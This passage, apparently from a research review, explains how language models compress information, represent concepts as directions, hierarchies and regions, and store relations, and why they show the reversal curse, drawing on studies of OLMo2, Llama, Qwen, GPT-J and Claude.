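3. Average these weights over all the text and compute their entropy, which is high if the activations spread evenly over the directions. Divide by the highest possible value and average over the layers.
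4. Repeat the calculation for the activations at one particular token, such as "Beth", and then for every other token.

If the activations at "Beth" all point in similar directions, their entropy is much lower than the entropy of all the activations together. The average reduction is the estimate of mutual information:

I(X;Z) = H(Z) − Σ P(x) H(Z | x)

Grouping the activations by the text that follows gives I(Z;Y). Long stretches of text almost never repeat, so the researchers group by between one and four tokens at a time. They call I(X;Z) complexity and I(Z;Y) expressivity, and define

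optimality = I(Z;Y) / I(X;Z)

In the family example, keeping both the name and the wording gives a score of 1/2, and keeping only the name gives 1. In theory, no representation can score above 1, because all of Z's information about the continuation comes from the input.

A model that scores below 1 may still be compressing as well as possible. The true limit depends on how predictable the text is, and reaching it may require keeping more than one bit about the input for each bit about the continuation. Computing that limit for natural language was impractical, so Conklin and colleagues use the simpler limit of 1. They justify this by noting that all the models keep far less information than the level at which they expect the two limits to differ. When they say that training approaches optimal compression, they mean this simplified limit.

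The researchers tested OLMo2 7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model from late 2024, at many points during pretraining. In the first phase, its activations gained information about both the input (complexity) and the continuation (expressivity). The second phase was much longer and began as the prediction error levelled off. When the researchers grouped by single tokens, complexity fell in this phase while expressivity stayed about the same. When they grouped by three or four tokens, both fell. They suggest that both fell because the input and the continuation are the same kind of data, so a model can't easily compress one without the other.

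Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky had predicted two such phases in 2015, and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby observed them in 2017 in small networks that classify handwritten digits. Later researchers questioned how general the pattern was, finding that the compression phase could depend on the network's nonlinear function and that a network could generalise without compressing. The pattern also occurs in OLMo2 7B, a large language model, but this doesn't settle whether compression makes the model generalise.

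A model may form categories before it does most of its compression. Shani and colleagues found that the earlier OLMo-7B's agreement with human categories rose from near zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 training steps, then improved slowly. The layer with the best agreement also moved from 29 to 23.

The 32-billion-parameter OLMo2 model went through the same two phases as the 7-billion one, but the 1-billion model completed only the first, then fluctuated and drifted slowly away from the limit. Conklin and colleagues suggest that a model needs a minimum number of parameters to compress a given amount of data. Size alone can't explain their other results, because Pythia 1.4B did compress, while Pythia 6.9B was still expanding late in training. Both Pythia models were trained on about 300 billion tokens, 7.5% of the 4 trillion used for OLMo2 1B. A small model may compress a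 modest amount of text well but fail on a much larger amount, and a larger model may need more text before it starts to compress.

The same estimates show roughly what the models keep. Most of the measured information concerned the current token and the three before it. The 1-billion-parameter model kept more about the current token and less about its context than the larger models did. A detail that seems to be discarded may still be present, because the method uses only the direction of an activation and only 100 reference directions. The detail could survive in small differences that hardly affect the estimate. Conklin and colleagues claim only that the numbers are useful for comparing models on the same text.

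### Does better compression mean better performance?

Conklin and colleagues compared 47 open models from six families by their average score on six benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and instruction following. The rank correlation with this average was 0.52 for optimality, −0.38 for complexity and only 0.08 for expressivity alone. So models that scored higher tended to keep less information about the current token for each bit they kept about the continuation.

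The researchers estimated how much the activations reveal about which of two responses to a prompt is preferred, using 10,000 samples from Tulu, a dataset of paired preferred and rejected responses. This preference information predicted benchmark performance even better, with a correlation of 0.76. It also predicted instruction following on its own (0.39), which optimality did not (0.07).

The preferred responses in Tulu are often the more relevant or correct ones, so "preference information" can reflect correctness as well as what people like. A model whose activations separate correct answers from incorrect ones would score highly on this measure, and it would probably do well on benchmarks too. The correlation between preference information and benchmark performance therefore doesn't show how much taste or politeness contributes. Post-training increased preference information in the Llama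 models and Gemma 3, but had no consistent effect in earlier Gemma models.

Shani and colleagues found no significant correlation between L and scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The two studies differ in almost every respect:

| | Shani and colleagues | Conklin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Single words from psychology experiments | 10,000 samples of web text |
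| What compression means | Few bits for the group labels | Little information about the input in the activations |
| What counts as loss | Distance from the centre of the group | Missing information about the continuation |
| Models | 13 instruction-tuned models, 0.5 to 9 billion parameters | 47 open models |
| Performance | MMLU | Average of six benchmarks |
| Correlation | −0.20 (p = 0.51) | 0.52 (p < 0.001) |

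In both studies, models with better compression scores did better on the benchmarks on average. The correlations have opposite signs because a low L is good, whereas a high optimality is good. But the smaller study's correlation, unlike the larger study's, could easily be due to chance. With 13 models, a correlation has to be about 0.55 in size to reach the usual threshold for significance. A standard 95% confidence interval around −0.20 runs from about −0.68 to 0.39, so the true relationship could be as strong as the one that Conklin and colleagues report.

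There is also little reason to expect L to predict performance, because its formula doesn't include what a model has to predict. The formula also doesn't correct for the scale of the vectors. Doubling every number in an embedding quadruples the distortion but leaves the groups unchanged. L does seem to depend on the model family. All four Gemma models had an L between 2.26 and 2.47, although their MMLU scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.72. Gemma-2-9B had the worst L of all 13 models and the best MMLU score.

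Optimality is more closely related to what language models do, since it measures information about the continuation. Its correlation with performance is also stronger evidence because it comes from more models and benchmarks. But models from the same family share much of their training data and methods, so the 47 models are not independent tests. Better data could also improve both compression and benchmark scores without one causing the other. Conklin and colleagues suggest using optimality to decide when to stop pretraining, but they have not tested this. Researchers could test for causation by training otherwise identical models with different amounts of pressure to compress and comparing their performance.

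Even if the link were causal, it would be between averages over a large amount of text. If a story mentions only once that Beth is older than her sister, and a model's activations lose this fact, the model could no longer identify the older sister. Yet how close its compression is to optimal, measured over 10,000 web pages, would hardly change.

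## How do tokens become concepts?

Before a model can retain a fact about someone, it has to identify that person from tokens, which often don't correspond to units of meaning. Developers typically build a tokenizer by starting with single characters and repeatedly merging the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a large sample of text, until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Common words end up as single tokens, while rarer ones stay split where the merging stopped. Llama-2's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which means north or east. The model's layers have to combine these pieces into a representation of the whole word.

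### Assembling a name

Information moves only forward through the text, so a language model can't combine all the tokens of a name until the last one. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gives an example in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the token "Jordan" could refer to a country or to many different people. Attention adds the information that the previous token was "Michael". Feed-forward blocks then use the combination to add facts about the player, such as his links to basketball and Chicago. The later words aren't available at this position, so the model retrieves many facts at once. Attention later copies the relevant fact to the position where the model predicts "basketball".

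In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024), Sheridan Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B to identify the token at a position and the tokens just before it. At the last token of a multi-token word or name, the probes' accuracy fell sharply within the first few layers. This suggests that the model replaces the pieces with a representation of the whole, although the pieces may survive in a form that linear probes can't read. They then used the size of this drop to search for other sequences that a model treats as units. One list of high-scoring sequences includes "reticulum", "hydroxyl" and "thank you for your understanding", but also fragments of code and the string "-2-2007-061". So the method seems to find familiar chunks of text, only some of which are concepts.

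Guy Kaplan and colleagues tested the assembled representation more directly in *From Tokens to Words*, also from 2024. They took the activation at the last piece of a split word and gave it to the model as an input embedding. The model could often treat this single vector as the whole word, although it had never received such an input in training. Kaplan and colleagues say the model has an "inner lexicon" larger than its tokenizer's vocabulary.

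### A concept as a direction

Once a model has assembled "robin", its activation has to encode that a robin is a bird, that it is small, and much else. According to the linear representation hypothesis, each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. If v is a vector of length one in that direction, the strength of the concept in an activation h is their dot product:

v · h = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + …

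Suppose an activation has only two numbers. Let the direction for "bird" be (0.6, 0.8) and the direction for "small" be (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to it. These are the scores of three animals:

| Animal | Activation | Bird | Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | (4, 2) | 4 | 2 |
| Ostrich | (0, 5) | 4 | −3 |
| Mouse | (2.4, −1.8) | 0 | 3 |

For the robin, the bird score is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 4. The ostrich has the same bird score, although its first number is 0. The hypothesis also predicts the effect of editing an activation. Subtracting five times the "small" direction from the robin gives (4, 2) − (4, −3) = (0, 5), which is the ostrich. The bird score doesn't change, because the two directions are perpendicular.

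### Animals, birds and robins

"Bird" and "small" can vary independently, but "bird" and "animal" can't, since every bird is an animal. Kiho Park and colleagues proposed a geometry for such hierarchies, in which each step down is perpendicular to the concept above it. For example, "animal" could be (2, 0, 0), "bird" (2, 1, 0) and "robin" (2, 1, 1). The step from "animal" to "bird" is (0, 1, 0), and its dot product with "animal" is zero. If "fish" is (2, −1, 0), an edit can turn "bird" into "fish" without changing the "animal" component. Park and colleagues found approximately this pattern in the unembedding matrix. That matrix has one fixed vector for each token, so it has no vector for a name like "Babe Ruth" that spans more than one token.

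Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, looked for hierarchies in the activations of four open models from 2024 and 2025. They used places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics, and kept only examples that the model classified correctly in a multiple-choice test. The method has four steps:

1. Take the activation s at the last token of a child's name, such as "Osaka", in a prompt like "Osaka is part of".
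2. Measure how small changes to s affect a later activation o that represents the parent, "Japan". The average of these effects over many examples is a matrix W, which gives the approximation o ≈ Ws + b.
3. Run this approximation backwards from a parent's activation to get a direction for "part of Japan" among the children's activations.
4. Assign each new child to the parent whose direction has the largest dot product with it.

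The third step lets the method handle parents it has never seen. For places, the researchers learned W from Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested it on Asia and Africa. They also edited the child's activation in every layer, subtracting its real parent's direction and adding another parent's. An edit counted as successful if the new parent became more probable than the old one. This is a fairly weak test, because a third answer could still be more probable than both.

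The table gives the results for organisms and places, on examples that all four models had classified correctly.

| Model | Organisms: correct parent | Organisms: successful edits | Places: correct parent | Places: successful edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.81 | 0.35 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.76 | 0.55 |

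The hierarchy is readable in all four models, but in Qwen3 14B the directions for organisms hardly affect the answer. Sakata and colleagues suggest that this model may use a nonlinear representation when it predicts the word. The method also makes mistakes that a consistent tree would rule out. In Llama 3.1 8B, the method correctly placed the dolphin among the cetaceans but classified it as a fish at the next level up. The multiple-choice filter should have removed cases where the model lacks the relevant knowledge, so the directions are probably at fault.

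Results were best when W kept only about 150 to 250 of the several thousand dimensions in an activation. These dimensions differ between domains. A matrix learned on one domain could often identify parents in another, but edits based on it succeeded much less often, and for some pairs of domains almost never. The researchers also compared the overall shapes formed by the concept vectors, by tracking how points join into clusters and loops as the distance between them grows. The average difference was 1.88 between two hierarchical domains and 4.87 between a hierarchical domain and ordinary nouns from texts such as film reviews. Part of this gap may arise because the hierarchical vectors had gone through W and the averaging step, whereas the nouns were raw activations.

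### More concepts than dimensions

An activation in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers, so at most 4,096 directions can be perpendicular to each other. The model surely distinguishes more concepts than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, it does so by using more directions than it has dimensions and letting them overlap slightly.

Three directions at 120° to each other in a plane illustrate superposition. The dot product of any two is −0.5. If only concept A is active, with strength 1, the scores for the three concepts are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ignoring negative scores correctly leaves only A. If B is also active with strength 0.3, its score is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so B is lost. If all three are active with strength 1, they cancel out. Superposition therefore works best when few concepts are active at once. It also works better in high dimensions, where the dot product of two random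 directions is much smaller, typically about 0.016 in size for 4,096 dimensions.

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these overlapping directions without labels. It is a small network that researchers train on a model's activations:

f = ReLU(Eh + b)

ĥ = Df + c

The first step converts an activation h into a much longer list of feature strengths f, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The second step rebuilds the activation by adding up the columns of D, each multiplied by its feature's strength. Training minimises

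‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation, and the second penalises using many features. Researchers then read the passages where a feature is strongest and give it a name, such as "bird".

The second term can distort hierarchies. Suppose the activation for robins is "bird" + "red breast", two perpendicular vectors of length one. Representing this with two features takes a total strength of 1 + 1 = 2. A single "robin" feature along the diagonal rebuilds the same activation with a strength of √2, about 1.41, so training favours it if robins are common enough to justify a separate feature. The "bird" feature then responds to sparrows and ostriches but not to robins. David Chanin and colleagues called this absorption in 2024. Anthropic researchers reported a related problem in a one-layer transformer in 2023. A feature in a small autoencoder often splits into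 several narrower ones in a larger autoencoder, so the number of features depends partly on the autoencoder size that the researchers chose.

The features an autoencoder finds also depend on its random starting values. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, using the same data but different starting values, and found that only about 30% of the features were shared between runs. A feature that appears in just one run can still be useful, but the features from a single run can't be treated as the definitive list of the model's concepts.

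### When one direction isn't enough

An autoencoder's output is a flat list, which can hide structure that spans several features. In 2024 Joshua Engels and colleagues grouped related features from GPT-2 and Mistral 7B and found that the days of the week lie on a circle, as do the months. With Monday as day 0, an ideal circle puts day k at

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

A single direction can't capture the cyclic order of the days of the week. If the seven days are evenly spaced on a unit circle, the dot product with Monday's direction is 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday, so it doesn't distinguish the day after Monday from the day before. "Two days later" isn't a fixed direction either. Going from Monday to Wednesday adds about (−1.22, 0.97) and going from Thursday to Saturday adds about (0.68, −1.41), though both are rotations of about 103°. Engels and colleagues edited the circle in Mistral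 7B and Llama 3 8B and found that the models use it to answer questions about what day it will be. This is evidence against one dimension per concept, but not against linear readability in general, because a linear probe can still read both coordinates of the circle.

Context also moves concepts in ways that a single vector can't describe. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) placed about 1,000 words in a neutral prompt ("Thinking of the following concept") and in prompts about categories, perception, situations, feelings and general knowledge. They subtracted each word's neutral activation from its activation in the new context. The leading direction explained only 7% to 15% of the variation in these displacements, whereas it would explain nearly all of it if every word moved in the same way.

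Some of the variation is related to the words' meanings. Concrete words moved in more similar directions than abstract ones, and words with many close neighbours in Word2Vec moved less far. These correlations were modest, at most about 0.4 in magnitude. Hu and colleagues also found that the pattern carries over between models. To predict how "river" moves in Llama 3.1 8B, they averaged the movements of other words in Llama, giving more weight to words that move like "river" in Qwen2.5-7B. These predictions were better than chance in Llama, Ministral and Gemma models, while predictions with shuffled weights were not. Post-training can't be the cause, because none of the 23 models in the study, which had 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, had received any, but similar pretraining data might be.

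Researchers who steer a model by adding the same vector in every context are therefore using an approximation. One alternative is to describe a concept as a region. In *Capsule Lens*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026) fit a cone around the average direction of each concept's examples and cut it off at the examples' smallest and largest vector lengths. Regions fitted to 50 examples contained 94.3% of new examples on average. The procedure would give a similar figure for almost any set of points, because each of the region's three limits is set by the most extreme of 50 examples. A new example has about a 1 in 51 chance of falling outside any given limit, and so roughly a 6% chance of falling outside at least one.

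The number of examples of *other* concepts that fall inside a region is more informative. Tang and colleagues use a score on which 0.5 means that a region is as likely to contain a non-example as an example. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, concepts defined by particular tokens scored 0.786, while concepts defined by human labels for meaning scored 0.566. So, at least in a model of this size, the regions separate tokens fairly well but barely separate meanings.

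### Concepts a model can put into words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Wes Gurnee and colleagues, Anthropic, July 2026) looks for concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does. The study mainly uses Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model whose size Anthropic has not published.

Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, measures how a small change to an activation affects the last layer at the same position and at later ones. Averaging these effects over 1,000 prompts gives a matrix J for each layer. This uses the same kind of average as Sakata and colleagues' W, but it covers everything the model might output and not one relation. Multiplying an activation by J and then by the unembedding matrix gives a score for every token:

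softmax(U · norm(Jh))

Here norm rescales the vector and U is the unembedding matrix. In an average context, this activation would make the model more likely to produce the highest-scoring tokens at some point. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J and works less well in earlier layers.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" scored high in the middle layers, although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. General concepts appeared as groups of words. After the model read "shark" at the start of a list, "whale", "fish" and "ocean" scored high. After it read eight animals, animals in general scored high, including many that had not yet appeared in the list. At any point in a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far were present, even across all the middle layers combined.

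Gurnee and colleagues also tested when the model settles on a concept, without using the J-lens. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they replaced the input vector for the country's name with a mixture of two countries' vectors. In early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the proportions of the mixture. From a little over a third of the way through the layers, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them as the proportions changed.

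To test whether the model uses these concepts, the researchers measured how strongly an activation points along two J-lens directions and exchanged the two values. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a similar hidden step, the swap produced the expected new answer in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the hidden step worked in earlier layers than swapping the answer itself, as expected if the model identifies the spider first and then computes the number of legs. This is evidence against the possibility that the swap works only because the "spider" direction already contains some "8".

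The J-lens directions also affect the model's answers much more than their share of the variance suggests. For 90 questions, the researchers built a vector for the hidden concept without using the lens, by averaging activations from prompts that imply the concept. They split this vector into a combination of up to 25 J-lens directions and a remainder. The J-lens part accounted for only about 10% to 15% of the vector's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of cases. Swapping the remainder worked in 28% of cases, and in 6% when the researchers kept the swap from affecting the J-lens part in later layers.

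The J-lens can find a concept that doesn't affect the model's output in a given task. After the model read a passage in Spanish, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed both its answer about the passage's language and its example of an author in that language, which went from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when the task was to continue the passage, the model wrote in Spanish despite the swap. "Spanish" was among the top J-lens tokens in both tasks, but the model must also have represented the language in some other way to keep writing in it.

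Removing the ten strongest J-lens directions at every position also affected some tasks much more than others. The most severe version reduced accuracy almost to zero on questions with an unstated intermediate step, but barely affected accuracy on multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment judgements. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its reasoning, presumably because the intermediate results were then in the text.

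The evidence that models use one representation of a concept for many purposes is weaker. The researchers swapped countries, months, animals and numbers in prompts that asked for different facts about them, such as a country's capital or its language. Only 76 of 192 swaps gave the expected answer, rising to 101 at double strength. Countries worked best and number words worst. The model may handle small numbers differently, or the J-lens may have the wrong directions for them.

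Nanda replicated the core results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. He accepts that models have a shared store of intermediate concepts and regards the J-lens as a rough way of finding it. He also considered a simpler explanation for how models complete prompts like "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". The model might combine a general "French" direction with a "capital city" direction and get Paris without identifying France as a separate step. The timing of the swaps in Claude is evidence against this, but for some prompts in Qwen, swapping the country and swapping the city were about equally effective.

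The study's title refers to a neuroscience theory that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has experiences. In the same commentary, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, welcome the parallels but note that Claude lacks a body, a lasting memory of events and most of the recurrent activity that sustains the brain's workspace.

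The lens itself has limits that matter more for studying reasoning. It has directions only for single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and an idea with no short name may not appear at all. It detects almost nothing in roughly the first third of the layers, and it is unclear whether those layers lack such concepts or the lens fails to detect them. Its readout is also an unordered collection of concepts. For the family prompt from the first section, a readout with "Alice", "mother" and "Beth" would not show which woman is the mother.

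## How do models store relations between concepts?

To complete "The capital of France is", a model needs the concepts of France and Paris and the link between them. The prompt doesn't state that link, so the model has to have stored it in its parameters during training. Researchers have described stored links as fixed steps between vectors, as matrices and as separate one-way entries, and each description fits part of the evidence.

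### Relations as offsets

Static embeddings suggested the simplest answer. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues showed that taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". If every relation worked like this, each would be a single vector b that leads from the subject s to the object o:

o ≈ s + b

The step from "France" to "Paris" would then also lead from "Japan" to "Tokyo".

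Adding a fixed vector b can't represent every relation exactly. Miles Davis and Louis Armstrong both played the trumpet, but adding b to their two different vectors gives two different results, which can at best both be near "trumpet". The problem is worse for relations that hold in both directions. If adding b to Alice's vector gives the vector for her spouse, Bob, and adding b to Bob's gives Alice's, then 2b = 0. This means b is zero, so adding it to any person's vector returns that same person as their spouse.

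Offsets also do badly inside a transformer. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) tested offsets on GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model from 2021. For each relation, they averaged the difference between object and subject activations over eight examples. Adding this average to a subject's activation reproduced the model's answers much less often than a method that also multiplies the activation by a matrix.

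### Linear relational embeddings

That method is the linear relational embedding, which Alberto Paccanaro and Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 2000 for small networks:

o ≈ Ws + b

The matrix W solves the trumpet problem because it can discard differences between subjects. Suppose the first number in a musician's vector encodes the instrument and the second encodes the year of birth. A matrix that keeps the first number and sets the second to zero turns both (1, 3) and (1, −2) into (1, 0). Adding b to this result then gives the vector for "trumpet".

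Hernandez and colleagues estimated W and b from GPT-J's own computation:

1. Take eight examples of a relation. Write seven of them out in full, followed by the eighth without its object, such as "Miles Davis plays the".
2. Record s, the activation at the last token of "Miles Davis" in an earlier layer, and o, the last-layer activation from which the model predicts "trumpet".
3. Measure how small changes to s affect o. As in the study of hierarchies in the previous section, W is the average of these rates of change, here over all eight examples, and b is the average of o − Ws.

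They then multiplied W by 2.25, because the averaged rates underestimate how much o differs between two real subjects. For four relations they checked, o actually changed about 2.5 to 4.3 times as much as W predicted.

A linear relational embedding is less likely than an ordinary probe to have learned the task by itself, because it comes from the model's own derivatives. It also reproduced GPT-J's answers better than a linear regression fitted to the same number of examples.

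### Which relations are linear?

Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations and about 11,000 facts, ranging from capitals and past tenses to stereotypes about occupations. They kept only the facts that the model predicted correctly. Their first measure, faithfulness, is the share of new subjects for which the linear formula and the full model predict the same first token.

The second measure tests whether the formula can guide an edit. To make GPT-J answer that Miles Davis plays the guitar, the researchers took the output activation o′ for Cat Stevens, a guitarist, and ran the formula backwards:

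Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

They added Δs to the activation for Miles Davis and checked whether "guitar" became the model's top prediction. In practice they used an approximate inverse, because the exact one amplifies noise. These are some of the results for GPT-J:

| Relation | Different answers in the dataset | Faithfulness | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective to comparative | 57 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
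| Country to largest city | 24 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Country to capital | 24 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| First name to gender | 2 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Athlete to sport | 5 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| Person to university | 69 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Person to occupation | 31 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Company to headquarters | 163 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| Person to mother | 962 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| Person to father | 968 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| Company to chief executive | 287 | 0.06 | 0.31 |

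For 48% of the relations, a linear formula reproduced the model's answers more than 60% of the time. The formulas did worst on relations whose answers are names of people or companies. GPT-J named dozens of chief executives correctly, so it had stored these facts, but no single linear formula could reproduce its answers. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that relations with so many possible answers may need a nonlinear computation over several layers.

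Some of the high scores are less impressive than they look. Guessing a gender at random would be right about half the time. The score for universities is inflated because the test checks only the first token, and many of the names start with "University". The researchers also chose the layer for each relation to make the edits work as well as possible. Still, the edits do more than write the answer into the activation, since replacing the subject's activation with the output activation for "guitar" worked less well.

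A linear relational embedding can also reveal a stored fact that the model's answer contradicts. The researchers gave GPT-J 11,891 prompts that repeated a falsehood, such as "The capital city of England is Oslo", and then asked for the fact. The model's top prediction was correct in only 2% of cases, but applying the relation's formula to the last mention of the subject gave the correct answer in 54%.

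### Is the relation in the matrix or in the subject?

Newer models show the same spread. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) report that faithfulness in OLMo-3-7B, an open model from 2025, was 87.5% for capitals and 7.5% for fathers. They argue that the difference comes mainly from the subject's activation, not from the relation.

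To test this, they used prompts that don't mention a particular relation, such as "France is known for". They used the model's rates of change to estimate which tokens the activation at "France" makes more likely, then checked how high the model's answer to each relation ranked among these tokens. The correct capital was in the top five for 42% of countries, and the correct father for 1% of people. Across 28 relations, the typical rank of the answer had a correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness. So a linear formula tends to work when the answer ranks high based on the subject alone.

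The correlation was lower in six other models, between 0.43 and 0.69. The correlation also does not hold at the extremes. Few names are "known for" their gender, but a formula can do well on gender because there are only two possible answers.

In a second experiment, Rohweder and colleagues separated the two parts of the formula, using 22 countries whose capital isn't their largest city. They computed the subject part, Ws, with the formula for largest cities and added the b from the formula for capitals. This mixture gave the correct capital for 12 countries, as many as the unmixed formula for capitals, while b alone gave none. The b term seems to mostly determine which relation the formula computes, with Ws supplying what the model has stored about the country. But the two roles aren't fully separate. Combining Ws from the formula for capitals with b from the formula for largest cities gave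 the correct largest city for only 8 countries, compared with 12 for the unmixed formula.

This fits the account of "Michael Jordan" in the previous section, where the model first adds many facts to the activation at a name and later selects one. It also means that a failure may have nothing to do with the relation. For the actor Barry Sobel, OLMo's activation promoted tokens such as "Jewish" and "Holocaust", which suit the Brazilian rabbi Henry Sobel. Rohweder and colleagues recommend checking which person a model associates with a name, and scoring whole answers instead of first tokens.

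In their study of hierarchies, Sakata and colleagues fitted a separate matrix for each level and domain. For "is a", one matrix links athletes to sports professions and another links animals to their groups. Edits often failed with a matrix from another domain, so the models don't seem to use a single formula for "is a" in every domain.

Even within a domain, the method can be much better at reading a relation than at changing it. For research topics, it found the correct parent in 53% to 69% of cases across the four models, but only 12% to 19% of edits succeeded. In Llama 3.1 8B, an edit changed Hank Aaron from a baseball player to a soccer player, but a similar edit failed to change LeBron James from a basketball player to a tennis player.

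Hernandez and colleagues found that linearity differed little between several phrasings of the same relation, but Rohweder and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Giovanni Valer and colleagues in which it did vary with phrasing. Rohweder and colleagues also cite evidence that relations are more linear when their subjects and objects often occur together in the training text.

### The reversal curse

All these formulas run in one direction, from France to Paris. A person who learns that Paris is the capital of France can also say which country has Paris as its capital, but *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) showed that language models often can't. A model trained on "A is B" may fail to produce A when given B.

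They invented 30 facts about fictitious people for each of three groups. In the first group, the name came before the description, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". In the second, the description came first. The third group gave its facts in both orders, to show the model that such statements are reversible. The researchers wrote 30 paraphrases of each fact in each order and trained GPT-3, a 2020 model with up to 175 billion parameters, on all of them. They then asked about the first two groups in new words:

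| Order in training | Accuracy in the same order | Accuracy in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When given a description, the model assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random name from the training set. This was true for every model size tested, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters.

GPT-4 showed a similar asymmetry on real facts. It named a parent for 79% of requests about 1,000 celebrities, but given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name him as her son. This result is weaker evidence because nobody outside OpenAI knows in which orders these facts appeared in GPT-4's training data. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 to avoid questions about private individuals, although Llama-1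 models without such training had the same difficulty.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that "A is B" is only shorthand. The reverse of a fact swaps the names and uses the inverse relation, so the reverse of "Alice has daughter Beth" is "Beth has mother Alice".

### Why training stores only one direction

Next-token training on the sentence "Alice's husband is Bob" adjusts the model's parameters to make "Bob" more likely after "Alice's husband is". Berglund and colleagues suggest that this may add information about Bob to the model's representation of Alice. But the adjustment depends only on how well the model predicts Bob from Alice, so it doesn't reward adding information about Alice to the representation of Bob.

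Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, prove a version of this for a transformer with one layer and no feed-forward block. Such a model stores its facts in a single matrix, which determines how strongly each name in the input promotes each name in the output. A simplified matrix for one couple looks like this:

| | Input: Alice | Input: Bob |
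|---|---|---|
| **Output: Alice** | 0 | x |
| **Output: Bob** | 1 | 0 |

The 1 in the matrix stores the fact that Alice's husband is Bob. A positive x would store the reverse fact, that Bob's wife is Alice, but x has no effect on how well the model predicts the training sentence. In this setting, training tends towards the matrix that fits the data with the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values. The norm here is 1 + |x|, so it is smallest when x = 0. With many couples, the model gives every possible wife the same score when asked who Bob's wife is.

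The same proof suggests an unusual remedy, which is to add sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob". In the simplified matrix, these replace both zeros with ones, and the norm becomes

√(3 + x² + 2|1 − x|)

This is about 2.24 at x = 0 but 2 at x = 1. The smallest matrix now includes the link from Bob to Alice, although no training sentence contains it. The full proof covers many couples but assumes that the vectors for "husband" and "wife" are exact opposites. In a pretrained model with 1 billion parameters, adding such sentences raised accuracy on reversed questions from near zero to 50%.

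*Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) proposes another cause of the reversal curse. A transformer represents an entity in its lower layers when the entity is the subject and in its upper layers when it is the predicted object, and may fail to connect the two representations. Linear relational embeddings also separate the two roles by layer, because the subject representation s comes from an earlier layer than the object representation o.

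### What removes the curse?

Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 had no trouble reversing a fact when it was stated in the prompt. The model can therefore apply the inverse relation, but it can't retrieve a fact stored during training in the reverse direction. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) likewise concludes from controlled experiments that the cause is the order of the training text, not a failure to learn what inverse relations mean.

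Training on both orders also works, and in the same experiments it made accuracy in the two directions nearly identical. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, greatly improved reversal by also training models on text with the word order reversed but names kept intact. Large training sets already contain common facts in both orders, which can hide the problem, but many rare facts appear in only one order.

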